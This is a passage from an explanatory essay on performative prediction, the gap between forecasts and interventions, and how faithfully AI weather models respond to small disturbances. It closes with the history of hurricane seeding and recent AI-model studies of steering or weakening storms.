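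Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models. They run a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss over time ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They keep every model it produces and pick one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable however people respond, even if their responses jump. At the school with the cutoff, the forecast from a model refitted to all past pupils, not just the latest, would hover around 50%. About 40% of pupils would graduate when it was slightly above 50%, and 70% when it was slightly below. In the long run, no other fixed forecast would have fitted those pupils better. But whether a particular pupil got help would depend on the random draw.

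### Why stability is not safety

A stable model, meaning one its developer has no reason to change, may still do no good. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can also be the worst one available. Their example is abstract, but the same formula can describe an imaginary bus company. The company runs θ buses, up to ten, and each carries 0.75θ passengers because more frequent service attracts more people. Its profit, in arbitrary units, is the total number of passengers minus running costs of θ²/2.

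With eight buses, the company carries six passengers per bus and makes a profit of 16. Its model treats the six passengers per bus as fixed and calculates that running only six buses would raise the profit to 18. The company cuts two buses, but passengers per bus fall to 4.5 and the profit falls to 9. Refitted to the new data, the model recommends 4.5 buses (perhaps one runs half the day), then about 3.4, and so on towards zero. Zero is stable because with no buses there are no passengers, so the refitted model still recommends running none. Zero is also the least profitable choice, while ten buses would have earned 25.

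This company meets every condition of the convergence theorem, with γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75. In the example of Miller and colleagues, retraining leads to the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues had proved a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be, but for the bus company that limit is 15 buses, more than the ten it has. If ε is below γ/(2β) and the data respond regularly enough, the performative risk has only one local minimum. A developer can then find the optimum by trying small changes and measuring their actual effects.

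Accurate forecasts can be unhelpful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can always learn to make predictions that match outcomes on average, even when people's responses change abruptly with the forecast. In one example, an event's probability is one percentage point higher than any forecast up to 50% and one point lower than any forecast above 50%, so no single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number slightly above it is right on average, and no test that varies smoothly with the forecast can distinguish these forecasts from the true probabilities.

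Those forecasts are always about 50%, so they contain almost no information, and their average squared error is 0.25. Forecasting 0% would have made the event happen only 1% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.01. In this example, the apparently perfect forecasts score about as badly as the worst fixed forecast.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor also has to steer outcomes. But forecasting 100% also has an error of 0.01, and it makes the event happen 99% of the time. A forecaster that aims only for accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer almost preventing the event to almost guaranteeing it. If the event is a bank failure, whether it happens matters far more to depositors than the forecast's accuracy.

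### Several learners at once

A forecaster that is stable alone can become unstable when others forecast the same outcome. Suppose the outcome in the running example averages 10 minus half the sum of everyone's forecasts. A single forecaster has a gain of −0.5, and its forecasts settle at 6.67. Two forecasters who start with the same forecast have a combined gain of −1, and their forecasts alternate between two values forever unless the first is exactly right. Three have a combined gain of −1.5, and their forecasts reproduce the diverging sequence in the table.

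In this linear example, the forecasts can only settle, repeat or grow without limit, but they can become chaotic if something keeps them within bounds. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that all predict the same outcome and also influence it, much as hedge funds forecast a price and then move it by trading. Each learner's model divides a total weight of 1 among several features of the data, and each learner shifts the outcome in proportion to its influence, such as a fund's capital. After every round, the learners adjust their weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced their error.

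Piliouras and Yu proved that, under some technical conditions, learners that adjust in small enough steps converge to models that are both stable and optimal. They also proved that, for any fixed step size, learners in a two-feature version become chaotic once their combined influence exceeds a threshold. Smaller steps raise the threshold, but adding enough learners can always push their combined influence past it.

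In their simulation, the stable weight on one of the two features is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05, the update rule implies that a single learner with an influence of 1 settles at that weight. Small disturbances still die out with eight identical learners but grow with nine. At a combined influence of 14, Piliouras and Yu found chaotic behaviour, which persisted when the learners had only noisy estimates of their errors. This result matters because the theorem guarantees chaos only for some starting points, which could be rare. One learner with an influence of 14 would behave the same way, so the chaos depends on the combined influence rather than the number of learners.

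Monitoring averages may not reveal the problem. Under the same update rule, the weight's long-run average is still 0.7 even when the weight is chaotic. The guarantee Farina and Perdomo prove also covers several learners at once, but it too concerns the mixture of models used over time, so it doesn't rule out large swings from one round to the next.

### Responses that lag and drift

One objection to the framework is that real responses can jump abruptly and depend on what came before. Random mixtures handle the jumps, at least on average. But the distribution map also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever its history. Loan applicants may need years to learn how a new model treats them, and some learn faster than others.

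In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let a population's response to a model depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability then requires both a population that no longer changes under the model and a model that best fits that population. Brown and colleagues found conditions under which retraining still converges, and showed that it ends near an optimal model.

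Memory can make retraining more stable or less so. In the running example with a gain of −1.5, suppose the outcome starts at 5 and moves only halfway towards its new level in each round. The forecasts then go 5, 3.75, 4.06, 3.98 and settle at 4, because slow adaptation dampens the overreaction. Suppose instead that the gain is 0.6, which would normally be safe, but each forecast influences the outcome for two rounds. If the first two forecasts are both 5, the sequence goes 5, 5, 16, 22.6, 33.2 and keeps growing. A developer who measures the response over a single round could therefore be wrong in either direction. Waiting for people to finish adapting may take too long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when a developer has to learn from real deployments.

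Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from outside sources and the rest responds to the model. The outside share weakens the feedback, multiplying the factor εβ/γ by 1 − α. If half the data in the running example came from outside, a gain of −1.5 would shrink to −0.75, and retraining would converge. However, the stable model moves whenever the outside data change. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most proportional to the initial error plus the total distance that the stable model moves. Retraining therefore keeps up with slow drift but may do badly when conditions change fast.

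The biggest practical obstacle is that hardly anyone has measured these responses. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Such a study would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and it would cover only the models that the researchers tried. Most experiments use simulated responses, as Perdomo and colleagues did when they combined real credit records with simulated reactions from applicants.

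A developer who doesn't know ε can't use the convergence theorem to show that a system is safe, but can use it to recognize a warning sign. If the theorem's conditions hold, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before. When the changes keep growing, and neither noise nor outside drift explains them, the feedback is too strong for the developer to assume that retraining will settle.

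## Why an accurate forecaster can be wrong about interventions

A model can fit the data from its own deployment perfectly and still be wrong about an action that those data don't contain. Suppose the operators of a power grid have records of 100 high-risk days. They ran backup generators on all of them, and the grid failed on 5. A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk of failure on high-risk days. An AI agent with control authority then uses the model to decide whether the generators are worth their cost, treats 5% as acceptable and leaves them off. But 5% was the risk with the generators running. If the risk without them is 40%, the grid will fail on about 40 of the next 100 high-risk days instead of 5.

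The agent used the wrong probability. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)), a notation popularised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x. A low barometer reading predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. The grid's records give P(failure | high-risk day), which is 5%. The agent needed P(failure | high-risk day, do(no generators)), which is 40%.

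Ordinary testing would not expose the mistake, because the test days come from the same records. On those days, a forecast of 5% has an average squared error of about 0.05, compared with 0.17 for a forecast of 40%. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore mean choosing the one that misleads the agent. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would adding a column for whether the generators ran, because they ran in every record.

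Records that include some days without generators can be even more misleading. Suppose the operators left the generators off on another 50 high-risk days because an engineer had inspected the lines and found them sound, and a failure occurred on only one of those days. The records would then show failures on 5% of days with generators and 2% of days without them. A model with no data on the inspections would make generators appear to cause failures. Leaving the generators off on a few days chosen at random would reveal their real effect, but it would also lead to some extra failures.

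Retraining doesn't solve the problem either, because no single forecast is correct. The agent leaves the generators off when the model forecasts 5% and starts them again when it forecasts 40%, and each action makes the forecast that prompted it wrong, as with the school that helps pupils below a cutoff.

### The Lucas critique

In the grid example, the effect of the generators stays the same and the data merely fail to show it. When people are involved, the effect of an action can itself depend on the policy behind it. The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument against the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Such a model has the form

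y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x is government policy and e is a random shock. The numbers in θ describe how households and firms behave, such as how much of an increase in income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then changed x and calculated what would follow.

Lucas objected that the model's parameters, θ, change when policy changes, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. If λ is the rule the government follows, θ is a function of λ, θ(λ). So a model that describes the economy exactly under the old rule can be wrong under a new one.

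One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated every change in the credit as permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit to make companies invest sooner, and a company that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that lasts a year on average, after an average of five years without one, would increase investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. In the extreme case of frequent but always brief credits, the increase was about 7 times as much. These figures assume that companies adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat.

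His treatment of inflation shows how a reliable pattern can vanish when someone tries to exploit it. Firms that see their own prices rise can't tell at once whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. If firms expect 2% inflation, output is 1% higher than usual in years when inflation reaches 4%. A model fitted to those years implies that holding inflation at 4% would keep output 1% higher, but the gain disappears once firms expect 4%.

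Lucas attributed much of the models' forecasting success to the forecasters' habit of re-estimating them and correcting for recent errors, which let the models follow changes in θ without explaining them. He concluded that the features behind good short-term forecasts were "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". Frequent retraining can likewise keep a machine-learning model's forecasts accurate while revealing little about how people would respond to a new policy.

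Despite his critique, Lucas thought economists could forecast a policy's effects when a government follows a stable rule that people understand, because people's responses then become more predictable. An agent that changes its rule often, or keeps it secret, makes those responses harder to predict.

### The missing butterfly effect

A model can forecast the weather accurately and still respond wrongly to a small disturbance, even though the atmosphere has no expectations and the Lucas critique therefore doesn't apply to it. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) traced these wrong responses to what the training data leave out.

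An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a short time later, usually 6 to 24 hours. Feeding each output back in produces a longer forecast. Developers typically train these models on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Their forecasts rival or beat those of the best physics-based models, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

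The AI weather models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested lack the butterfly effect in Lorenz's 1969 sense, in which smaller errors grow faster. In physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, small disturbances grow exponentially at the same rate whatever their size. The AI models are still chaotic, much like the Lorenz-63 system, but they wrongly imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

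Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause in three systems: the ERA5 reanalysis; PlaSim, a simplified general circulation model that simulates the global atmosphere from physical equations; and a version of Lorenz-96 with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. For each system they trained some networks to forecast and others to "backcast", or work out earlier states from later ones. Backcasting should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about the past. The Lorenz-96 equations quickly blow up when run backwards. Yet a network trained on ERA5 could backcast skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecasts. The networks had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one.

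Lorenz-96 allowed a cleaner test because the researchers could choose how much of the system to include in the training data. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received only the slow variables and others received all of them, with states 1, 5 or 10 solver steps apart. With only the slow variables and the longest interval, the networks behaved like AI weather models: they forecast well, could backcast and had no butterfly effect. With all the variables and the shortest interval, small errors grew rapidly and backcasts blew up, as they should, but forecast errors were about seven times as large.

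Their explanation is that coarse training data leave out the fast, small motions through which errors first grow. The network still learns the average influence of those motions on the large ones, which is enough for a good forecast. Similarly, a model that tracks only the density of a crowd can forecast how long a stadium takes to empty, but not what happens if one person stops in a doorway.

In Lorenz-96, the coarse network's Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about an eighth of the true one. If a small push grows 256-fold in the true system, it only doubles over the same period in a model with an eighth of the exponent. A controller using such a model could push much harder than necessary. It could also rely too heavily on long-range plans, because errors it can't observe grow just as slowly in the model.

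Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether the same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, a leading weather model, by running its official versions without retraining them. Its developers had trained separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. A forecast counts as skilful here while its predicted departures from normal conditions correlate at 0.6 or higher with the actual departures. With 24-hour steps, Pangu-Weather was skilful for 9.3 days and small disturbances grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, it was skilful for only 2.0 days, but small disturbances grew rapidly, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones.

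Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this growth "butterfly-like" because some of it may not be physical. The 1-hour network produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and it could become unstable near the poles. Disturbances also did not necessarily grow fastest where it was raining, whereas in physics-based models they do. Skill may also have fallen because a network with 1-hour steps feeds its own errors back in 24 times a day. In Lorenz-96, networks trained only on the slow variables generally kept the coarse behaviour even at the shortest interval, so short steps alone don't restore the butterfly effect.

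Newer AI models that generate many possible forecasts have not clearly solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a physics-based ensemble and found that all four reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The evidence is limited because it comes from five-day forecasts that all began on one date in June 2021. At scales of about 400 kilometres, three of the models also started with nearly as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, which left little room for rapid growth.

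These results show that forecast skill doesn't guarantee a realistic response to small disturbances. A model might still have both, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the trade-off may be solvable. Until it is solved, anyone who wants to use an AI weather model for control, as researchers have tried with simulated hurricanes, has to test its responses as well as its forecasts.

### Where AI weather models respond realistically

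Larger disturbances give more encouraging results. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) started Pangu-Weather from a season's average weather, which is smoother than any single day in its training data. They cancelled the model's drift so that nothing would change unless they disturbed it, then tried four local disturbances. Nothing in the training prevented a local change from affecting the whole globe at once, and they expected that to happen.

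In Hakim and Masanam's experiments, the effects spread much as theory and observations suggest they should. Gentle, constant heating of the tropics around Indonesia set off waves that reached North America. A disturbance in the winter jet stream over the Pacific produced realistic storms. When they added an area of low pressure with no matching wind, air first rushed inwards and then, over about six hours, turned to flow around it, as expected on a rotating planet. Weak low-pressure systems in the subtropical Atlantic became hurricanes only if their pressure started at least about 5 hectopascals below normal. A strong one died out when all moisture was removed from the air.

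The agreement is mostly qualitative, since Hakim and Masanam did not run the same tests on a physics-based model. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*. For 12 Pacific cyclones, they used the AI model FuXi to find the disturbance, within a size limit, that would most change the forecast around the storm five days later. They then put the same disturbances into WRF, a physics-based model, and found that they also grew faster there than random ones. This is good evidence that an AI model can find disturbances that strongly affect a storm forecast, which is part of what a controller needs. It is weaker evidence about the real atmosphere, because WRF is also a model and the disturbances changed only wind and temperature, partly because AI models still handle moisture poorly.

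These findings are compatible with AI models failing to reproduce the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that AI and physics-based models behave similarly when disturbances are large. The AI models are least reliable for very small disturbances, whose effects depend on motions missing from the training data.

Missing variables cause similar trouble in climate models. In *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, Falasca (2025) trained neural networks on a simplified climate-like system with practically unlimited data. When the data included every variable, the networks responded correctly to pushes. When some were missing, the result depended on which variables Falasca modelled and how the networks represented the rest. More data of the same kind could not make up for a missing variable, just as more grid records could not make up for the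 missing inspections. Falasca also cites ACE2, an AI climate model that reproduced normal conditions well but misjudged how warmer seas in particular regions would change the Earth's energy balance. Other researchers have since addressed that case, so known failures can sometimes be fixed, but finding the ones nobody has tested for is harder.

### Harmful models that still score well

Checking a model's accuracy after deployment may not expose such mistakes, because acting on a forecast can make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that forecasts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients forecast to live longest,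 who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71, although 20 more patients have died. The model now separates survivors from patients who died more accurately because its use has lowered survival in the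 group that already fared worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not a freak case. If a treatment helps every group, or at least harms none, and doctors reserve it for patients with a good forecast, the AUC can never fall after deployment. Whether a change in the AUC is good or bad news depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
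|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a bad forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a bad forecast | Harm | Benefit |

The proofs cover a simple setting with one treatment, two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. A hospital that judged its model by AUC alone could keep a harmful model or withdraw a helpful one.

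A model is calibrated if events it forecasts at 40% happen 40% of the time. Checking calibration is more revealing, but the result is no easier to interpret. In the radiotherapy example, the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive, so the check would find a mismatch. But it would also find one if using the model had saved lives, because more patients would survive than forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, and so is useless for deciding on treatment.

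Retraining the model, the usual response to poor calibration, makes matters worse here. The new model forecasts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which matches the new data. The hospital continues to deny them radiotherapy, now with a lower forecast to justify it. The model is performatively stable, so retraining will never reveal the harm.

Such a policy can also outlast the reasons for it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their forecast chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't see that in its records, because none of them receive the treatment.

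Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well as accuracy. Current guidance from American and European medical regulators focuses mainly on accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can still mislead if other aspects of care changed at the same time. They think the best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

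## Weather: steering storms with AI forecast models

A hurricane happens only once, so nobody can test an intervention on it the way a hospital can test a model's effect on patients, by giving the model to some caregivers and withholding it from others. People began trying to change hurricanes in 1947, long before AI weather models existed, and never managed to show what effect their attempts had.

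### Seeding hurricanes, 1947 to 1983

Cloud seeding usually relies on supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below 0°C. Dry ice or silver iodide makes them freeze, which releases heat. In October 1947 Project Cirrus, a joint effort by General Electric's laboratories and the US military, tried this on a hurricane that had crossed Florida and was heading out to sea. A bomber dropped about 80 kilograms of dry ice into the storm's outer clouds.

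*70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, by the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, reports that when the scientists flew out the next day, they found the storm about 160 kilometres west of where they expected it. It had turned 135 degrees to the left, and a day later it struck Savannah, Georgia. The storm killed one person and caused $2 million in damage in Georgia and South Carolina.

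Irving Langmuir, who headed the General Electric laboratories, was "99% sure" that the seeding had turned the storm. The chief of the US Weather Bureau disagreed and asked three of his staff to look for an unseeded hurricane with a similar track. They found one, and the threats of lawsuits faded. Their example proved that a hurricane can make such a turn without seeding, but not that this one would have. A better argument against Langmuir is that the storm turned within about a day, so the small disturbance from the seeding had very little time to grow.

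The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. The attribution problem is that only one of these outcomes can be observed. Settling the 1947 case would have required observing the same hurricane without the dry ice. Researchers can instead seed many storms chosen at random and compare them with the unseeded ones, or simulate the unseeded storm in a model they trust.

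Project Stormfury, which the US government ran from 1962 to 1983, shows how hard the first approach is. The scientists dropped silver iodide just outside a hurricane's eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the eye where the winds are strongest. They hoped the seeded clouds would grow into a new, wider eyewall, making the storm spin more slowly, like a skater stretching out their arms. They seeded four hurricanes on a total of eight days, and the winds fell by 10% to 30% on four of those days. They blamed the other four on faulty seeding or badly chosen storms, but they could have explained almost any failure that way.

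Hurricane Debbie, in August 1969, looked like the best evidence for seeding. Its strongest winds fell from 98 to 68 knots on the first day of seeding. The project's annual report, U.S. Navy and ESSA's *Project Stormfury* (1970), called the cause unproven but the data "very suggestive". Its main statistical argument was that central pressure had risen as fast as Debbie's in only 9% of 502 comparable periods in other storms. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if the eight seeding days were like those periods and independent of one another, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one such rise without seeding.

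Later observations undermined the theory. A 1985 evaluation, summarised in NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article*, found that hurricanes contain plenty of natural ice and very little supercooled water, so silver iodide has little to freeze. It also found that intense hurricanes often replace their eyewalls naturally. Their winds weaken while this happens, just as Stormfury's scientists expected them to after seeding.

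According to the National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction*, proving the theory would have taken several hundred experiments. At eight seeding days in about two decades, even 200 experiments would have taken about 500 years. Safety was one reason for the slow pace. In 1969 the project could seed a storm only if it had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of a populated coast in the next 24 hours. The U.S. Navy and ESSA reasoned that a storm seeded far out at sea would return to its natural state before it reached land. That may be true of its wind speed, but a storm that has moved slightly off its natural path need not return to it, and the project's computer model could not predict how seeding would affect a storm's motion.

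### Moving Hurricane Sandy in an AI model

The second approach takes little compute with an AI weather model, so a researcher can simulate the same storm with and without an intervention as often as they like. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) proposes using such models to find places where a small change would grow into a large one. The intervention would target the winds that steer a storm rather than the storm's own energy.

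The main example is Hurricane Sandy, which devastated parts of New York and New Jersey in October 2012. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*. They used Aurora, a Microsoft AI model, and started it from the weather about a week before Sandy reached New Jersey.

The researchers chose where to push by calculating finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast neighbouring parcels of air at a particular place will separate over a limited period. A high value marks a boundary in the wind, where air on one side will end up far from air on the other. They calculated the values about 5.5 kilometres above the ground, where winds steer hurricanes, and picked three sensitive sites in the Caribbean.

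At each site they made one change at the start of the forecast. Within a radius of 300 kilometres, and at three levels up to a height of about 3 kilometres, they added the heat that cloud seeding would release if it worked at 60% efficiency. This warmed the air by up to 21°C. They then let Aurora run for seven days and measured how far the storm ended up from its position in an unchanged forecast:

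| Change to the starting weather | Shift after seven days |
|---|---|
| Three guided sites, 60% efficiency | 361 km |
| Same sites, 30% efficiency | 121 km |
| Same sites, 10% efficiency | 9 km |
| Same sites, 60% efficiency, radius of 100 km | 18 km |
| Random sites, 60% efficiency (five sets) | 98 km on average, 30 to 135 km |
| Sites chosen from winds inside the storm | 55 km |

(The paper's abstract gives 323 kilometres for the guided sites, and the essay also uses that lower figure.)

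Within Aurora, the choice of sites mattered. The best of the five random sets of sites moved the storm much less than the guided set, and it happened to include a site close to one of the guided ones. Heating the air by 8 to 14°C at sites more than 3,000 kilometres from Sandy moved the storm only 27 kilometres, so strong heating alone was not enough.

For the first five days, the two versions of the storm stayed about 36 to 50 kilometres apart. Sandy then reached a region where it could either turn west towards New Jersey or continue out to sea, depending on exactly where it met an area of low pressure. The distance between the two versions grew tenfold in two days. Stormfury's 24-hour rule would not have guarded against such a delayed effect.

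The same sensitivity makes the size of the shift hard to control. Most of the change in the storm's response came at an efficiency of about 20% to 25%. An operator who expected 30% and got 10% would move the storm 9 kilometres instead of 121, and would not find out for days.

### How far the Sandy result reaches

Huang and colleagues say their main run exceeds anything engineers can do. They treat 10% efficiency as close to realistic because real campaigns increase precipitation by 5% to 15% over 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. The run at 10% efficiency moved Sandy by 9 kilometres. Even that run overstates what cloud seeding can do. The experiment used three circles, each with a radius of 300 kilometres and an area of about 283,000 square kilometres, at least 28 times the area of a real campaign. The air 3 kilometres above the Caribbean is also normally warmer than 0°C, so it contains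 no supercooled water for silver iodide to freeze. Stormfury's theory failed for a similar reason. The essay's estimate that control takes under 2% of the system's total energy comes from three-variable models, not from Aurora.

The evidence also comes from one storm in one model. Aurora's training data cover the period that includes Sandy, so the model may have forecast this storm unusually well. The data are unlikely to contain a block of air hundreds of kilometres wide that suddenly becomes 21°C warmer, so nobody knows whether Aurora responds to it as the atmosphere would. For a disturbance this large, that is probably a bigger concern than the missing butterfly effect, the failure of AI models to reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors.

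Pu and colleagues compared the AI model FuXi with a physics-based model for Pacific cyclones. In one case, a disturbance they found with FuXi sent a simulated typhoon west instead of north, more than 1,400 kilometres off its forecast track. The surrounding weather changed in much the same way in the physics-based model, which makes large track changes more believable. But the disturbance altered winds and temperatures in several distant weather systems at once, which no aircraft could do.

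Huang and colleagues also tried to move Sandy by heating sites in the North Pacific, where a disturbance can set off a wave that travels east along the jet stream. Their method of choosing sites with high Lyapunov exponents failed there, as those sites moved the storm 100 kilometres, less than the average of 168 for a grid of 25 sites. A second diagnostic did little better. They found the best site, which moved the storm 325 kilometres, only by trying all 25. Heating it together with its neighbours to the north and south moved the storm 508 kilometres. They could explain afterwards why waves from that longitude reached Sandy at the right moment, but they have not tested the explanation on another storm.

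An operator facing a real hurricane could run the same search in advance, since forecasting with an AI model takes little computation. But a search for the largest predicted effect also tends to select sites where the model most exaggerates the effect. The more sites the operator tries, the more likely it is that the top site ranks first partly because of the model's errors.

The experiment did not show whether anyone could choose the direction of the shift. Huang and colleagues scored each run only by the distance of the shift, so although both main interventions sent Sandy southeast, the scoring did not favour that direction. Qin Huang told Gizmodo, in *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, that the goal was to produce a measurable shift, and that a working system would have to correct the storm's course repeatedly towards the open ocean. In the same article, Kerry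 Emanuel, a hurricane scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that the altered track still passed dangerously close to Cape Cod and Nantucket.

Emanuel also warned that the earlier and weaker the push, the less predictable its effect. Controllers in the toy models pushed often and observed the system between pushes, but the Sandy experiment consisted of a single push followed by a week's wait. It was not a control simulation experiment, so it tested how sensitive the forecast was, not whether a controller could use that sensitivity.

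### Weakening an idealised cyclone hour by hour

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) describes a control simulation experiment that used a much more realistic atmosphere than Lorenz's equations. The researchers knew of no earlier published study that had done this. Their "true" storm was an idealised cyclone over a uniformly warm sea, simulated in the physics-based model SCALE with a grid spacing of 5 kilometres.

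The researchers created 101 versions of the starting weather that differed slightly in humidity, picked one at random as the truth and gave the controller the other 100 as its ensemble. Every hour for three days, the controller took in new observations and forecast one hour ahead. It then chose the next push using Ensemble Kalman Control, which treats the desired outcome as if it were an observation. The goal was to raise the storm's central pressure at the model's lowest level from about 955 hectopascals to 960, and a higher central pressure generally means weaker winds.

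The controller could only remove water vapour, and only from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the storm's centre. Sawada and colleagues also set a threshold to keep the interventions small. At each point, they divided the proposed change by the uncertainty about the humidity there. With a threshold of 0.9, the controller acted only where this ratio was at least 90% of its highest value, and with a threshold of zero it could act anywhere within those limits.

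The storm weakened at every threshold up to 0.925, although it took longer when the interventions were smaller. At 0.95 the controller had too few points to work with, and the storm did not weaken. The controller was given no information about how cyclones work, but in the successful runs it typically dried the air about 250 kilometres from the centre, upwind of the strongest thunderstorms, and shifted the drying around the storm as they moved. Less moisture then reached the eyewall, so less heat was released there.

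With the higher thresholds, each hourly intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study of cooling the sea surface had concluded that weakening a cyclone would require about 100,000 square kilometres. But the interventions removed about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air, which over 1,000 square kilometres comes to more than a quarter of a million tonnes of water. Sawada and colleagues compare this to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25% to 50%. Films that spread on water have cut evaporation by up to 50% under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how they would perform in a hurricane, and a crew would have to lay them somewhere new every hour.

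The result is best read as showing what a controller could do with a perfect model and excellent data. The controller and the simulated "true" storm both used the SCALE model, so forecast errors could come from the estimate of the storm's current state but not from the model's physics. If SCALE makes thunderstorms too sensitive to dry air, the real effect would be smaller than in the experiment, and the experiment could not reveal this because the simulated storm would have the same flaw. The controller also received far better observations than are available for real storms, with wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point every hour and wind errors of only 0.1 metres per second.

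Two changes would make the simulated test harder. The "true" storm could come from a different model, so that the controller has to cope with errors in its physics. The test could also be repeated with other "true" storms. Sawada and colleagues report only one and leave the success rate to later work, so the failure at 0.95 and the success at 0.925 could each be partly due to chance.

This work belongs to Japan's Moonshot programme, a government research effort with the largest stated ambition for controlling storms. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* describes the programme's goal as demonstrating by 2050 that weather modification is feasible. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which uses AI forecast models to look for changes that would reduce heavy rain, says the programme is exploring both technology and society's response to it. Sawada and colleagues, whom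 the programme funds, call their cyclone study an initial step and do not claim that anyone can control a real cyclone. The programme has methods for finding when and where to intervene in a simulation, but its cyclone work has yet to identify a practical way to carry out the intervention.

### What happens when weather responds to forecasts

If people could steer hurricanes, they would use forecasts to decide when to do it, which would make the storms' paths reflexive. A forecast that a storm will hit Savannah would prompt a diversion and so turn out wrong. Forecasters would have to predict the controller's decision as well as the weather, and residents would have to decide whether to leave before they knew if the diversion had worked. Future AI models would be trained on records that mix natural and steered weather, and would need labels to distinguish the two.

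Steering a storm could also lead to lawsuits. Emanuel told Gizmodo that someone who steers a storm away from New Jersey and into Nantucket should expect to be sued. In earlier American lawsuits over cloud seeding, defendants often won because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that seeding had caused the damage. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* proposes addressing this problem of proof by comparing large sets of simulations with and without the intervention.

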